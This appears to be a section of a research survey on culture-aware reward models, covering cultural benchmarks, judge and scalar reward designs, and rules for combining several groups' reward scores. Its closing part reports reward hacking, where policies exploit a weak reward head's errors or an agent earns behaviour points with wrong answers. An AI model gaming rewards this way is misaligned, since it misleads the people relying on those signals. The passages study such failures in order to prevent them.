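The team tested ordinary scalar reward models and generative judges, which are language models that compare the answers in words and then name the best one. The judges' prompt has a slot for the culture's name.

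| Accuracy on CARB (%) | Type | Arabic | Spanish | English | Japanese | German | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | judge | 69.9 | 72.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 83.4 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | judge | 70.4 | 73.7 | 71.5 | 76.5 | 85.3 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | scalar | 67.6 | 69.2 | 75.9 | 76.6 | 78.1 | 73.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scalar | 66.9 | 69.1 | 77.5 | 73.6 | 75.3 | 71.0 |

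The best scalar model, from the Chinese company Skywork, scored 67.6 in Arabic and 78.1 in German. Each culture has at least 800 prompts, so sampling error doesn't explain a gap that large. The mix of questions may explain a small part of it. Values were the hardest domain for every model, and they make up 39% of the Arabic prompts but 24% of the German ones. If a model scored 20 points lower on values than on the rest, the mix would account for about 3 of the 10.5 points.

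When the team trained the same policy with 17 different reward models, the reward models' accuracy on CARB explained over 60% of the variation in the resulting policies' scores on cultural tests. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general benchmark translated into 23 languages, explained less than 10%.

A good score can still come from superficial cues. The team edited 100 answers each for Arabic, Chinese and Spanish in four ways. One edit changed the central cultural fact but kept the culture's name, which should lower the score sharply. The others removed the name, translated the answer into another language or rephrased it, which should affect the score much less. The strongest models followed this pattern, but the weaker models' scores changed more after these surface edits than after the factual one. This is a serious weakness for a design that depends on naming the culture, because the model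 may reward an answer for mentioning the country.

### Think-as-Locals: writing the criteria first

Zhang, Chen and colleagues' remedy is Think-as-Locals, which trains a generative judge to write out criteria for a good answer in the given culture before it gives a verdict. It uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several outputs for the same input and reinforces those that score above their average.

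The judge's reward has two parts. The first is $+1$ for the right verdict and $-1$ for the wrong one. The second is how much writing the criteria first raises the log-probability of the correct verdict, compared with giving the verdict without them. For a one-token verdict, if the judge gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 without criteria and 0.8 after writing them, this part is $\ln(0.8/0.5)\approx 0.47$. Neither part measures whether the criteria describe the culture accurately, so wrong criteria that lead to the right verdict also score well.

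The team tested the method on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of both benchmarks.

| Model | CARB (%) | M-RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 62.6 | 77.1 |
| RM-R1, 7B, as released | 54.6 | 77.8 |
| RM-R1, 7B, retrained on the same data | 75.5 | 79.2 |
| Think-as-Locals, 7B | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Think-as-Locals, 32B | 84.3 | 89.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 72.6 | 90.1 |
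| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 76.0 | 92.3 |

The 7-billion-parameter judge gained 16.2 points on CARB and outscored an untrained model more than 30 times its size. Most of that gain probably comes from the training data, because RM-R1, an earlier method for judges that reason before deciding, rose from 54.6 to 75.5 after retraining on the same pairs. A fair estimate of the new reward's contribution is therefore the remaining 3.3 points.

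The training data also favour CARB, the team's own benchmark. Of the roughly 34,700 training samples, 15,459 are ones the team set aside while building CARB, and a judge can learn from them what an answer written from the wrong culture's reference tends to look like. The smaller gains on M-RewardBench, 3.3 points for the 7B judge, are consistent with this.

### CRISP: from written norms to a scalar reward

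A judge that writes out its reasoning is slow to use in training. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains an ordinary scalar reward model that takes the culture as input. It converts 1,629 written norms for 19 cultures, such as the German custom of opening a gift on receiving it, into preference pairs in three stages.

First, language models placed each norm in up to three social settings and wrote a scenario with a practical question. The scenario had to make the norm relevant without stating it. One model then tried to answer the question without seeing the norm, and another checked whether the answer was appropriate and whether the text gave the norm away. Questions that still failed after five rounds were discarded, which left 3,521 for training.

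Next, ten language models answered each question, and the team generated more answers of deliberately varied quality. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was given the norm and scored every answer from 1 to 5. For each question, the team then made up to eight pairs of answers with different scores and marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred.

Humans did not choose between any of the training answers. They checked only the scorer, on 100 answers. Its agreement with two annotators (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73) was about the same as the annotators' agreement with each other (0.70).

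The reward model takes the culture, scenario, question and answer as input and has one linear head. The CRISP team fine-tuned every weight of two small backbones with the Bradley–Terry loss, then tested them by best-of-N selection, in which six language models each wrote 16 answers per question and the reward model picked one from each set. NormCompass is the team's own held-out set of 222 questions, scored from 1 to 5. CultureForest is a separate benchmark with its own verifier, though two of the CRISP researchers helped create it.

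| Reward model that picks the best of 16 | Parameters | NormCompass | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 3.60 | 56.93 |
| CRISP | 0.6 billion | 3.87 | 58.89 |
| CRISP | 4 billion | 3.92 | 60.23 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 4 billion | 3.71 | 55.37 |
| QRM | 27 billion | 3.80 | 56.23 |
| INF-ORM | 70 billion | 3.83 | 55.44 |

On NormCompass, GPT-5.6 Sol scored both the training and test answers, so CRISP had learned the preferences of the model that graded it. CultureForest is the better test. On that benchmark, every general reward model did worse than random choice, and each did worse with 16 candidates than with 8. More candidates give a reward model more chances to pick an answer it overrates, so the general models seem to favour something that conflicts with the norms.

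Yuan and colleagues looked for the cause with 71 sets of three answers, alike in fluency and length. In each set, one answer followed the norm, one was vague, and one politely recommended the opposite of the norm. General models often distinguished the correct answer from the vague one but were much less reliable at distinguishing it from the polite, wrong one. In a scenario about a farewell at a German workplace, they preferred the wrong advice, which was to thank everyone and open the gift later in private.

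CRISP also worked as a training signal, raising a 4-billion-parameter policy from 3.27 to 3.69 on NormCompass and from 56.18 to 57.60 on CultureForest. Training the same policy with a general Skywork reward raised its NormCompass score to 3.52 but lowered its CultureForest score to 23.96.

The best-of-N test compared CRISP only with off-the-shelf general models that weren't trained on its cultural data. CRISP's lead therefore shows that this data helps, but not whether one shared model is the best way to use it.

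### The same idea for pictures

The reward model in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* uses one set of low-rank adapters and one head for all ten of its countries. A fixed instruction tells it to look for culturally accurate details, including family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and festivals. The instruction doesn't name a country, so the model has to infer it from the text-to-image prompt. The head also uses early visual features, because small details such as utensils can fade in later layers.

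On held-out pairs of images, the model picked the one people had preferred 83.5% of the time, compared with 76.8% for VQAScore, a general image metric, and 72.5% for GPT-4o. Its accuracy fell to 74.7% when the team removed the instruction at test time, but the model had been trained with the instruction, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input. The test set is about 15% of 3,323 pairs, or roughly 500, and the team had already removed pairs with close human scores, where people within a country are most likely to differ.

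### Labels and new cultures

CRISP needed about 85 written norms per culture and no preference labels from members of that culture, so it is attractive for countries with few or no participants in PRISM. However, its method can teach a model only what someone has written down as a rule. A head fitted to a few thousand Brazilian choices could capture whether Brazilian users like longer answers than French users do, which a norm about gifts can't.

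A developer can also train a single model on people's choices, with each annotator's country in the input. Because all countries share the same weights, data from countries with many annotators automatically informs predictions for countries with few. But the developer has no explicit penalty to control how far a country's predictions can depart from the average, and can't easily tell how far they do.

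Adding a country with a new head requires labels for that head but leaves the other countries' scores unchanged. A single model might handle a new country without any training if its backbone absorbed enough about the place. This is the design's main appeal, but these experiments didn't test it. Yuan and colleagues restricted CultureForest to cultures in their training data, and Think-as-Locals was trained with material in the three languages of its test. If the single model's scores for the new country are poor, the developer has to retrain the shared weights, which can change the scores for every other country. In use, a single model needs one pass per culture, as separate adapters do.

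### Stereotypes

A model that responds to a country's name will apply the same expectations to everyone from that country. Yuan and colleagues warn against using CRISP to make assumptions about individuals, and note that their data may simplify varied practices or carry over biases from the language models that produced them. CARB also includes a prompt that asks which beliefs about people in China are true. The winning answer describes them as collectivist and attentive to harmony, so a reward model that scores well on such items has learned to favour a generalisation.

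National heads and adapters have the same problem, since they also give everyone in a country the same score. Their generalisations at least come from the choices of the country's annotators, while a model given only the country's name can rely on what outsiders have written about it. PRISM's few dozen annotators per country aren't a very reliable source either.

### Checking what the model learned

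The swap test is easy to run on a single model because the developer changes only one word in the input. The result can be hard to interpret, however, because a CRISP scenario contains many other cues to its culture. Replacing "Germany" with "Japan" above a story set in a Berlin office produces a contradiction. The result is easier to interpret with prompts that could come from anywhere, such as the everyday requests in the five-country survey.

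A Think-as-Locals judge writes out its criteria, so a person from the culture can read them and look for errors, which they couldn't do with a list of 4,096 weights. But the judge may reach its verdict for other reasons, so the developer should also edit the criteria and see whether the verdict changes.

### A comparison on the same data

None of the four papers trains culture-specific heads or adapters on its own data, so their results can't show which design is better. The closest comparison in the sources covered so far is in CuMA, where a single adapter scored about ten points below routed adapters. The single adapter probably had the person's profile in its prompt, but the task was to predict survey answers.

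The country-level experiment proposed earlier could settle the question with two more models. Each would have one shared adapter and one head, trained on the same Community Alignment labels as the other models. The first would receive the name of the annotator's country, and the second would receive an arbitrary code, such as "group 3", that always stands for the same country.

If the named version matched the separate adapters on held-out people, a country would not need its own weights. If it also beat the coded version, the gain would come from what the backbone already associated with the country's name. The developer should then check whether those associations help on pairs where the country's annotators differ from the rest, because a stereotype would do the most harm there.

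## How are several cultural scores combined into one?

Separate heads, separate adapters and a single model given the culture as input all produce several scores for the same answer, one per group. If the answer is for one person whose group is known, the developer can rank the candidate answers by that group's score. If a single policy has to serve everyone, its training needs one target, so the developer has to decide how much weight to give each group's score. Better data won't determine those weights, because groups with different tastes would still disagree even if the developer knew their tastes perfectly.

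### One group's score for one user

For a known user, the usual formula adds a correction for the user's group $c$ to a shared score:

$$r_c(x,y)=r_{\text{shared}}(x,y)+\lambda\,\delta_c(x,y).$$

Eldagla and colleagues used this form for individuals, with $\lambda=1$. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, had earlier described reward models trained on different datasets as a shared reward plus a "reward drift" for each dataset.

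The multiplier $\lambda$ controls how far the score moves from the shared model. At 0, every user gets the shared score. At 1, users get the score fitted to their group, and above 1 the group's difference from the shared score is larger than its labels support. In the pooling example, the shared gap between A and B was $+1.05$ and the smaller group's own gap was $-1.39$, so the correction to the gap is $-2.44$. With $\lambda=0.5$ the combined gap is $-0.17$, and B ranks slightly higher. A correction reverses a ranking only when $\lambda$ exceeds the shared gap divided by the size of the correction, which is 0.43 here, so a small $\lambda$ mostly changes the ranking of pairs with nearly equal shared scores.

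If training already penalised large corrections, $\lambda=1$ gives the partially pooled score, and a lower value shrinks the correction a second time. If training had no such penalty, $\lambda$ acts as the partial-pooling weight $\omega$. A single value for all countries is then too low for a country with 30,000 labels or too high for one with 900, whereas the weight in Raj's method rises with the number of ratings. A developer can choose $\lambda$ for each country using labels from held-out annotators. The Bradley–Terry loss is a better guide than accuracy, because accuracy changes only when the predicted order of a pair changes. The developer can also vary $\lambda$ by subject, for example 0 for drug doses and 1 for table manners.

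### Three answers and three winners

When one policy serves everyone, the rule for combining scores can change which answer ranks first. Suppose three groups' heads score three answers to the same prompt as follows.

| Answer | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Average | Lowest score | Pairwise contests won | Average with head 1 halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | **1.10** | 0.1 | 0 | 0.60 |
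| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.97 | **0.9** | 1 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.4 | **2** | **0.83** |

Averaging selects A because head 1's score of 3.0 outweighs the two low scores. A rule that protects the worst-off group compares only each answer's lowest score and selects B. Pairwise majority selects C because heads 2 and 3 both rank it first and outvote head 1 in each comparison.

Halving every score from head 1 leaves that head's ranking unchanged, but C now has the highest average. The worst-off rule still selects B, and majority rule still selects C.

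### Averages and learned weights

The simplest way to combine the scores is a weighted average, with non-negative weights that add up to one. *MPO* (2025) describes this as one of the two common approaches to training a policy on diverse preferences, alongside the worst-off rule. The developer has to justify the weights. Weighting by population makes India count about 20 times as much as France, while weighting countries equally gives an Indian user about a twentieth of a French user's influence.

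In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a gating network to set the weights based on the prompt, so safety can count for more in a dangerous request than in a maths problem. Their model, ArmoRM, adds a linear layer with 19 outputs to a frozen reward model with 8 billion parameters. Each output predicts an answer's rating on one quality, such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity.

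Most of the 19 scores rose with the length of the answer. The team therefore subtracted from each score a multiple of the verbosity score, chosen so that the result no longer correlated with verbosity. On RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its backbone and 89.3 for a model with 340 billion parameters. The main comparison doesn't include a version with fixed weights, so the gain could come from the rating data as much as from the gate.

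A gate over national heads could give Japan's head more weight for a prompt about a wedding in Osaka. But if the developer trains the gate on pooled preference pairs, it learns the weights that best predict the pool, which favours the group with the most labels when a prompt has no cultural cue. Later gated models, including the mixtures of reward heads described earlier, mostly improve how the gate divides up prompts, which doesn't remove this problem.

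### The worst-off group first

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, took the worst-off rule from egalitarian social choice theory. Their method first learns several reward models from labels without group names, by alternating between guessing which hidden group produced each label and refitting each group's model. It then trains a policy $\pi$ to solve

$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

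where $u$ ranges over the groups and the last term keeps the policy near its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

The minimum is taken across the groups' average scores over all prompts and answers, so a group can get a poor answer to one prompt if other answers make up for it. The policy can also randomise between answers. If we ignore the last term, the best policy for the three-answer example gives B 87.5% of the time and C 12.5%. The lowest group average is then 0.925, compared with 0.9 for always giving B.

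Chakraborty and colleagues also proved that a policy trained on a single reward falls short of the best policy for a group, and that the gap is larger for more distinctive groups and smaller for groups that make up more of the population. They illustrated this with film reviews, where a majority cared about positive sentiment and a minority about brevity. A small language model trained on the single reward wrote very positive text but did not keep it short.

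*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same principle without separate reward models. The group's name goes into the prompt, and the policy learns directly from preference pairs. Each group has a weight in the loss. After each training example, the algorithm multiplies that group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, adjusts for the group's size and rescales the weights to add up to one. Groups that the policy serves badly therefore count for more in training.

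The team tested this on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. The most popular option in a country counted as the preferred answer, and a random other option as the rejected one. Adding group weights to the same training lowered the loss and raised accuracy for the worst-served country, and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served countries.

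The algorithm raised the weights of groups 2 and 5, which are Egypt and Japan if the groups follow the order in which the team lists the countries. Japan had the most data, so it wasn't short of labels, and Ramesh and colleagues trace the problem there to the base language model. They also report that the method helps little when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn, and that it can reduce average performance.

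The group with the highest loss isn't always the one with the most to gain. If people in a country split 50–50 on every pair, no model can get that country's loss below 0.69, while the loss for a country that splits 90–10 can reach 0.33. The algorithm would keep raising the weight of the divided country, though its predictions can't be improved. Subtracting from each country's loss the lowest loss that a model trained for that country alone can reach would correct for this. The problem was smaller in the survey test because each country had a single winning option per question.

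Later work has dealt with other weaknesses:

- *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that MaxMin policies write answers that score worse for a minority as its share of the data falls. The minority's reward model then rests on few labels, so the policy protects a badly estimated group. The remedy is a representation that all the group rewards share, much like the shared parts in earlier sections.
- *APPA* (2026) objects that both 2024 methods concentrate each update on the single worst group. That fits MaxMin better than the method of Ramesh and colleagues, whose weights shift gradually and leave every group some influence. APPA trains the policy with PPO and gives every group an adaptive weight at each step.
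- *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares standard ways of combining group rewards when each group keeps its data to itself. The groups score the policy's answers locally and send back only the rewards, which could suit countries that won't export preference data.
- *Projection Optimization* (2025) places the worst-off rule at one end of a family of rules with an adjustable parameter $p$.

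The generalised mean $\big(\tfrac13\sum_i s_i^{\,p}\big)^{1/p}$, where $s_i$ is the score from head $i$, is an example of such a family. At $p=1$ it is the ordinary average and picks A. At $p=0.5$ the three answers get 0.69, 0.97 and 0.86, so B wins. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, the mean approaches the lowest score. The calculation needs positive scores with a meaningful zero, which reward heads trained on comparisons don't produce.

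### Voting rules

A pooled model also applies a voting rule, although its developer may not have chosen one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that, in an idealised case with unlimited comparisons and a reward function that can take any values, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers exactly by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the number of alternatives each voter ranks below it, added up over all voters.

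A Borda count can rank one option first even when a majority prefers another. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though three of the five people prefer blue to red. Without green, blue would win by three points to two. A pooled reward model's ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the annotators compared.

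A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other one in a head-to-head vote, as blue does here. Sometimes none exists. If three groups rank A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Giving each answer a single score can't reproduce this cycle. A maximal lottery picks an answer at random, with probabilities chosen so that no alternative would win a majority against it on average. In this cycle, it picks each answer with probability one third.

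*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) tests reward models against two requirements. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to reproduce every majority choice whenever these choices contain no cycle. When the reward has to be linear in fixed features, any method that minimises a convex loss, including Bradley–Terry training, can fail. A single linear head fitted to everyone's labels may therefore rank an answer below one that every group likes less. Averaging separate heads avoids this, because if every head scores one answer above another, so does any average with positive weights.

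Researchers have started to design losses around voting rules. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes Differential Voting, which replaces the usual loss with smooth approximations of rules that pick a Condorcet winner. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) studies the case where each voter has compared only some of the answers, as annotators do.

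Each cultural head's ranking of the answers can count as one vote or be weighted by the size of the cultural group it represents. To turn the votes into a reward, the developer can sample several answers and score each one by the fraction of the others it beats in the vote.

### Why the heads have no common unit

Voting ignores the size of score gaps. That can be an advantage, because gaps from separately trained heads are hard to compare.

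Preference pairs determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so each head's zero point is arbitrary. Shifting it can change the winner under the worst-off rule, but not under an average, because adding a constant to one head raises every answer's average equally. In the example, adding 1 to every score from head 1 changes the lowest scores to 0.1, 0.9 and 1.1, and C wins instead of B.

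| Rule | Winner in the example | Can adding a constant to one head change the winner? | Can rescaling one head change the winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | A | no | yes |
| Worst-off group | B | yes | yes |
| Pairwise majority | C | no | no |

Within one group, the gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a member prefers one to the other. But a large gap can mean that people feel strongly, that they agree with one another or that they labelled carefully. Suppose that 99% of people in one country prefer A to B, and 80% of people in each of three other countries of the same size prefer B. The first country's gap is 4.60 in favour of A, and the other three add up to 4.16 in favour of B, so averaging the heads' scores ranks A higher. A pooled model trained on the same people's labels would rank B higher, because 60% of those labels favour B.

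Training also affects the scale of the scores. A penalty on large weights shrinks the scores of a country with few labels more than those of a country with many, so the country with few labels has less influence on the average. Longer training usually widens the gaps between scores.

Zeng and colleagues saw such differences when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model separately on each of five preference datasets and then scored the same data with every version. The means and spreads of the score gaps were quite different across versions. The datasets covered tasks such as summarising and harmless conversation, so the results can't show how far heads trained for different countries would diverge.

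### What normalisation can repair

A developer can fix the zero point by subtracting each head's score for a reference answer, such as the one the policy gave before training, from its score for the new answer. A score of zero then means that the group likes the new answer as much as the reference answer, and the worst-off rule maximises the smallest improvement.

To put the heads' scores on a common scale, the developer can divide each head's scores by their standard deviation, computed over either a fixed set of answers or the answers being compared. Yuan and colleagues used a fixed validation set to rescale CRISP's rewards to between 0 and 1 before training a policy.

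*GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately over the answers the policy has just written. It modifies GRPO, the algorithm that trained the Think-as-Locals judge. GRPO adds up the rewards and then normalises the sum. *Decomposer* (2026) points out that this lets components with a large variance dominate, whatever weights the developer intended. In the three-answer example, head 1's scores have a standard deviation of 1.11 and those of the other two heads 0.43. GDPO subtracts each reward's mean and divides by its standard deviation before adding, then normalises the sum across the batch. In the example, this gives A $-1.40$, B $0.51$ and C $0.89$. C scores highest whether or not head 1's scores are halved.

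Normalising scores over the current answers makes the result depend on which answers the policy wrote. With only two answers, every head that prefers one contributes the same amount, however strong its preference, so the sum becomes a majority vote.

Normalisation cannot recover how much each group cares about which answer it gets. Head 1's score gaps may be large because answer C insults the religion of the group it represents. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this information along with the arbitrary scale. It also enlarges tiny differences for a group that barely minds which answer it gets.

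People use rating scales differently, as the large personal offsets in PEBS show, so ratings do not provide a common unit. To account for this, *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) measured how often participants agreed with items or chose the ends of the scale, and repeated its analysis with each person's ratings standardised. Standardising removes every difference in overall level and spread between groups, including any that reflect real differences in opinion.

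*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) examines a similar offset between languages. It treats each language as shifting a reward model's score by a constant, which it estimates and subtracts. This is equivalent to using a different acceptance threshold for each language. The correction can't fix errors that depend on both the language and the particular item, and it relies on language detection, which someone could try to fool.

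### Learning the combination from data

The developer also has to decide whether to train the combination together with the heads or afterwards. *PRAGMA-VL* (Wen, Yang et al., 2026) compared three designs for judging answers to questions about images. GPT-4o rated each answer's helpfulness and harmlessness from $-2$ to 2 and chose weights for the two scores to suit the question. The single-head model learned only the weighted score. In the sequential model, two separate heads were trained and frozen before a small network learned to combine their outputs. The parallel model learned the two scores and the weighted score together.

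| Design | Weighted score, pairs at least 2 apart | Weighted score, pairs at least 4 apart | Helpfulness, at least 2 apart | Harmlessness, at least 2 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | 79.1% | 81.4% | – | – |
| Sequential | 85.5% | 86.8% | 92.6% | 87.9% |
| Parallel | 96.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 92.6% |

Wen and colleagues attribute the sequential model's weaker result to errors in the early heads that carry into the combined score. They also offer a proof that the parallel design has the lowest error. The single-head model wasn't given the separate ratings, so its performance gap can't be attributed to the design alone.

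Applying this result to cultures is difficult because training the parallel model requires a correct combined score for every answer. GPT-4o supplied these scores by choosing the weights. To combine India's and Brazil's preferences, a developer would first have to pick one of the rules above to compute the scores, which the model would then learn to reproduce. Fitting the national heads first and combining them afterwards may lose some accuracy, but it lets the developer change the weights later without retraining.

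Zeng and colleagues trained one model on all their datasets and tried to control each dataset's influence through the loss. Ordinary pooling weights each dataset by its size. Their method, MORE, instead chooses new weights for every batch so that the shifts the datasets cause in the model add up to as small a change as possible. The model then mainly learns what the datasets share. MORE brought the model's predicted probabilities closer to its accuracy, and in their experiments better-calibrated reward models led to better policies.

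On cultural data, MORE would suppress the differences that national heads are meant to capture. It could still help train the shared score $r_{\text{shared}}$, to which the developer adds the groups' corrections.

### Keeping several reward functions

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid merging altogether. They keep a small set of reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_k$ with weights $\alpha_j$ that add up to one. For each pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that prefer $y_1$ should equal the share of annotators who do:

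$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf 1\big[r_j(x,y_1)>r_j(x,y_2)\big]\approx p^*(x,y_1,y_2).$$

The error is the average squared difference between the two sides. In the pooling example, 74% of annotators prefer A. Any single reward function has to rank one answer higher, so its error is at least $(1-0.74)^2\approx0.07$. Two functions with weights of 0.74 and 0.26 have no error.

The method needs several annotators' choices on each pair but not their identities. It trains reward functions one at a time, each on the disagreement that the earlier ones leave unexplained. Finding a perfect set of functions is computationally intractable in general, but Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed for an average error of $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. In their experiments, the sets had a lower error than the best possible single reward function.

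The developer can then train one policy per reward function. The system can show every policy's answer, merge the answers into one, use the policy that best matches a user's stated preference, or pick a policy at random according to the weights.

The functions don't necessarily correspond to cultures. In the pooling example, the 26% who prefer B consist of 18 percentage points from the larger group and 8 from the smaller one, so the function that scores B higher mostly represents dissenters in the larger group. Halpern and colleagues point out that infinitely many mixtures can produce the same shares, so the true groups can't be identified from the data.

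They also prove that a developer can drop extreme functions with a limited loss of accuracy. A function counts as extreme if it disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator far more often than the best single function does. If every pair looked like the pooling example, the function favouring B would disagree 74% of the time and the one favouring A 26%. A strict threshold could therefore exclude a small culture's preferences as extreme.

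### Mixing policies instead of rewards

Another option is to train a policy for each group and combine the policies. In rewarded soups, which Alexandre Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, each policy starts from the same weights and trains on its own reward, and the developer then averages the policies' weights. The developer can change the balance between groups just by computing a new average, but must first fully train a policy for every group.

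*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reduces this overhead by sharing one backbone and giving each objective its own output layer for predicting the next word. At each word, the system mixes the layers' raw scores for all possible next words. The team reports that changing the mixing weights shifts the model smoothly towards the chosen objective and leaves the others stable. The objectives were qualities such as accuracy and engagement, not cultures. An output layer is also much larger than a reward head. With 4,096 features and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each group's layer would have about 524 million weights.

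*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives each reward its own learned prefix in a shared language model. They argue that conflicting rewards cancel one another when combined in the same update. Another prefix learns to produce answers that fail on at least one reward, and the system subtracts its word scores from the mixture. This is partly similar to the worst-off rule. The method is called PRISM but is unrelated to the dataset of that name.

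Mixing word scores doesn't escape the problem of weights and units. A policy trained to the optimum on reward $r_c$, with the usual penalty, gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_c(y)/\beta}$. Multiplying the groups' policies together, each raised to its weight $w_c$, gives

$$\prod_c \pi_c(y)^{w_c}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\sum_c w_c r_c(y)/\beta},$$

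which is the policy that the weighted average of the rewards would have produced. In the three-answer example it again favours A, and halving head 1 changes the result. Liang and colleagues standardise each reward within the group of sampled answers, which deals with scale. Mixing word by word is also only an approximation of this formula, because the probabilities have to add up to one at every word.

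They report that their method beat the best reward-mixing method on science questions by 17.8, 8.0 and 0.6 points with three small language models. The models were rewarded for correct answers and for using the required format. Most of the 17.8-point lead comes from format. On GPQA, the harder set of questions, 81% of answers had the right format, compared with at most 28% for the other methods, while accuracy was 33.0% against 30.8%. The 8.0-point lead seems to come from an arithmetic error. The three GPQA results for that model average 47.6%, not the reported 58.45%, and the correct average reduces the lead to about 2.6 points.

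Picking one group's policy at random for each request gives a different result from multiplying the policies. In the three-answer example with equal weights, a third of requests would get A and two thirds would get C. Each answer would fully suit some group but would often go to someone from another group.

### Errors in the weakest head

Every reward head makes errors, so optimising for a high composite score selects overrated answers as well as good ones. Suppose three heads have equal weight and independent errors, with standard deviations of 0.3, 0.3 and 1.2. The third head contributes $1.44/(0.09+0.09+1.44)$, or 89%, of the variance of the error in the sum. If the errors follow a normal distribution, it also accounts for 89% of the expected overrating in the highest-scoring answers. In a cultural model, the head with the largest errors will usually be the one for the country with the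 fewest labels.

Several teams have reported related problems:

- *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that, when several reward models train an image generator, the weak ones are the ones it exploits.
- *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a reward for a language model agent that added points for good behaviour to points for a correct answer. The agent could earn the behaviour points with a wrong answer, and they were often easier to get.
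- *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a fixed sum can lead to shortcuts even when every reward is valid, since very different sets of scores can have the same total.

If Mexico's head had learned from a few dozen people to score longer answers higher, a policy trained on the sum of the heads' scores could lengthen its answers for everyone.

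Giving the neglected group more weight may not help either. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to diagram business processes, using a reward that combined several quality scores. For the smaller model, putting extra weight on one quality didn't improve that quality, and equal weights gave the best results on all of them. This is probably because the sampled answers were already similar on the favoured quality, so their rewards differed little.

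*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) protects against a faulty model by using either the lowest score from several reward models or their average score minus a multiple of the variance of the scores. Both methods select B in the three-answer example, though the second does so only if the multiple is above about 0.07. The models in the ensemble all estimate the same preference, so disagreement between them indicates error. National heads, however, may disagree because the countries' preferences differ. Penalizing that disagreement would then push the policy towards answers that no country objects to but perhaps none likes much.

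Taking the lowest score also gives a noisy head a lot of influence. If a head trained on few labels underrates a good answer, the rule rejects it, even if every group would have liked it. This is consistent with the finding that MaxMin serves a minority worse as its labels become scarcer.

The experiments on weak or unbalanced rewards used images, agents, maths problems and process diagrams. There doesn't seem to be a direct test with cultural scores yet. Such a test would compare a policy trained on the sum of the scores from several countries' heads with one trained on the lowest of those scores, while gradually reducing the number of labels from one country. New annotators from every country would then judge the answers. If the scores from the head with fewer labels kept rising while that country's annotators' approval stayed flat or fell, the policy would be exploiting the head's errors.
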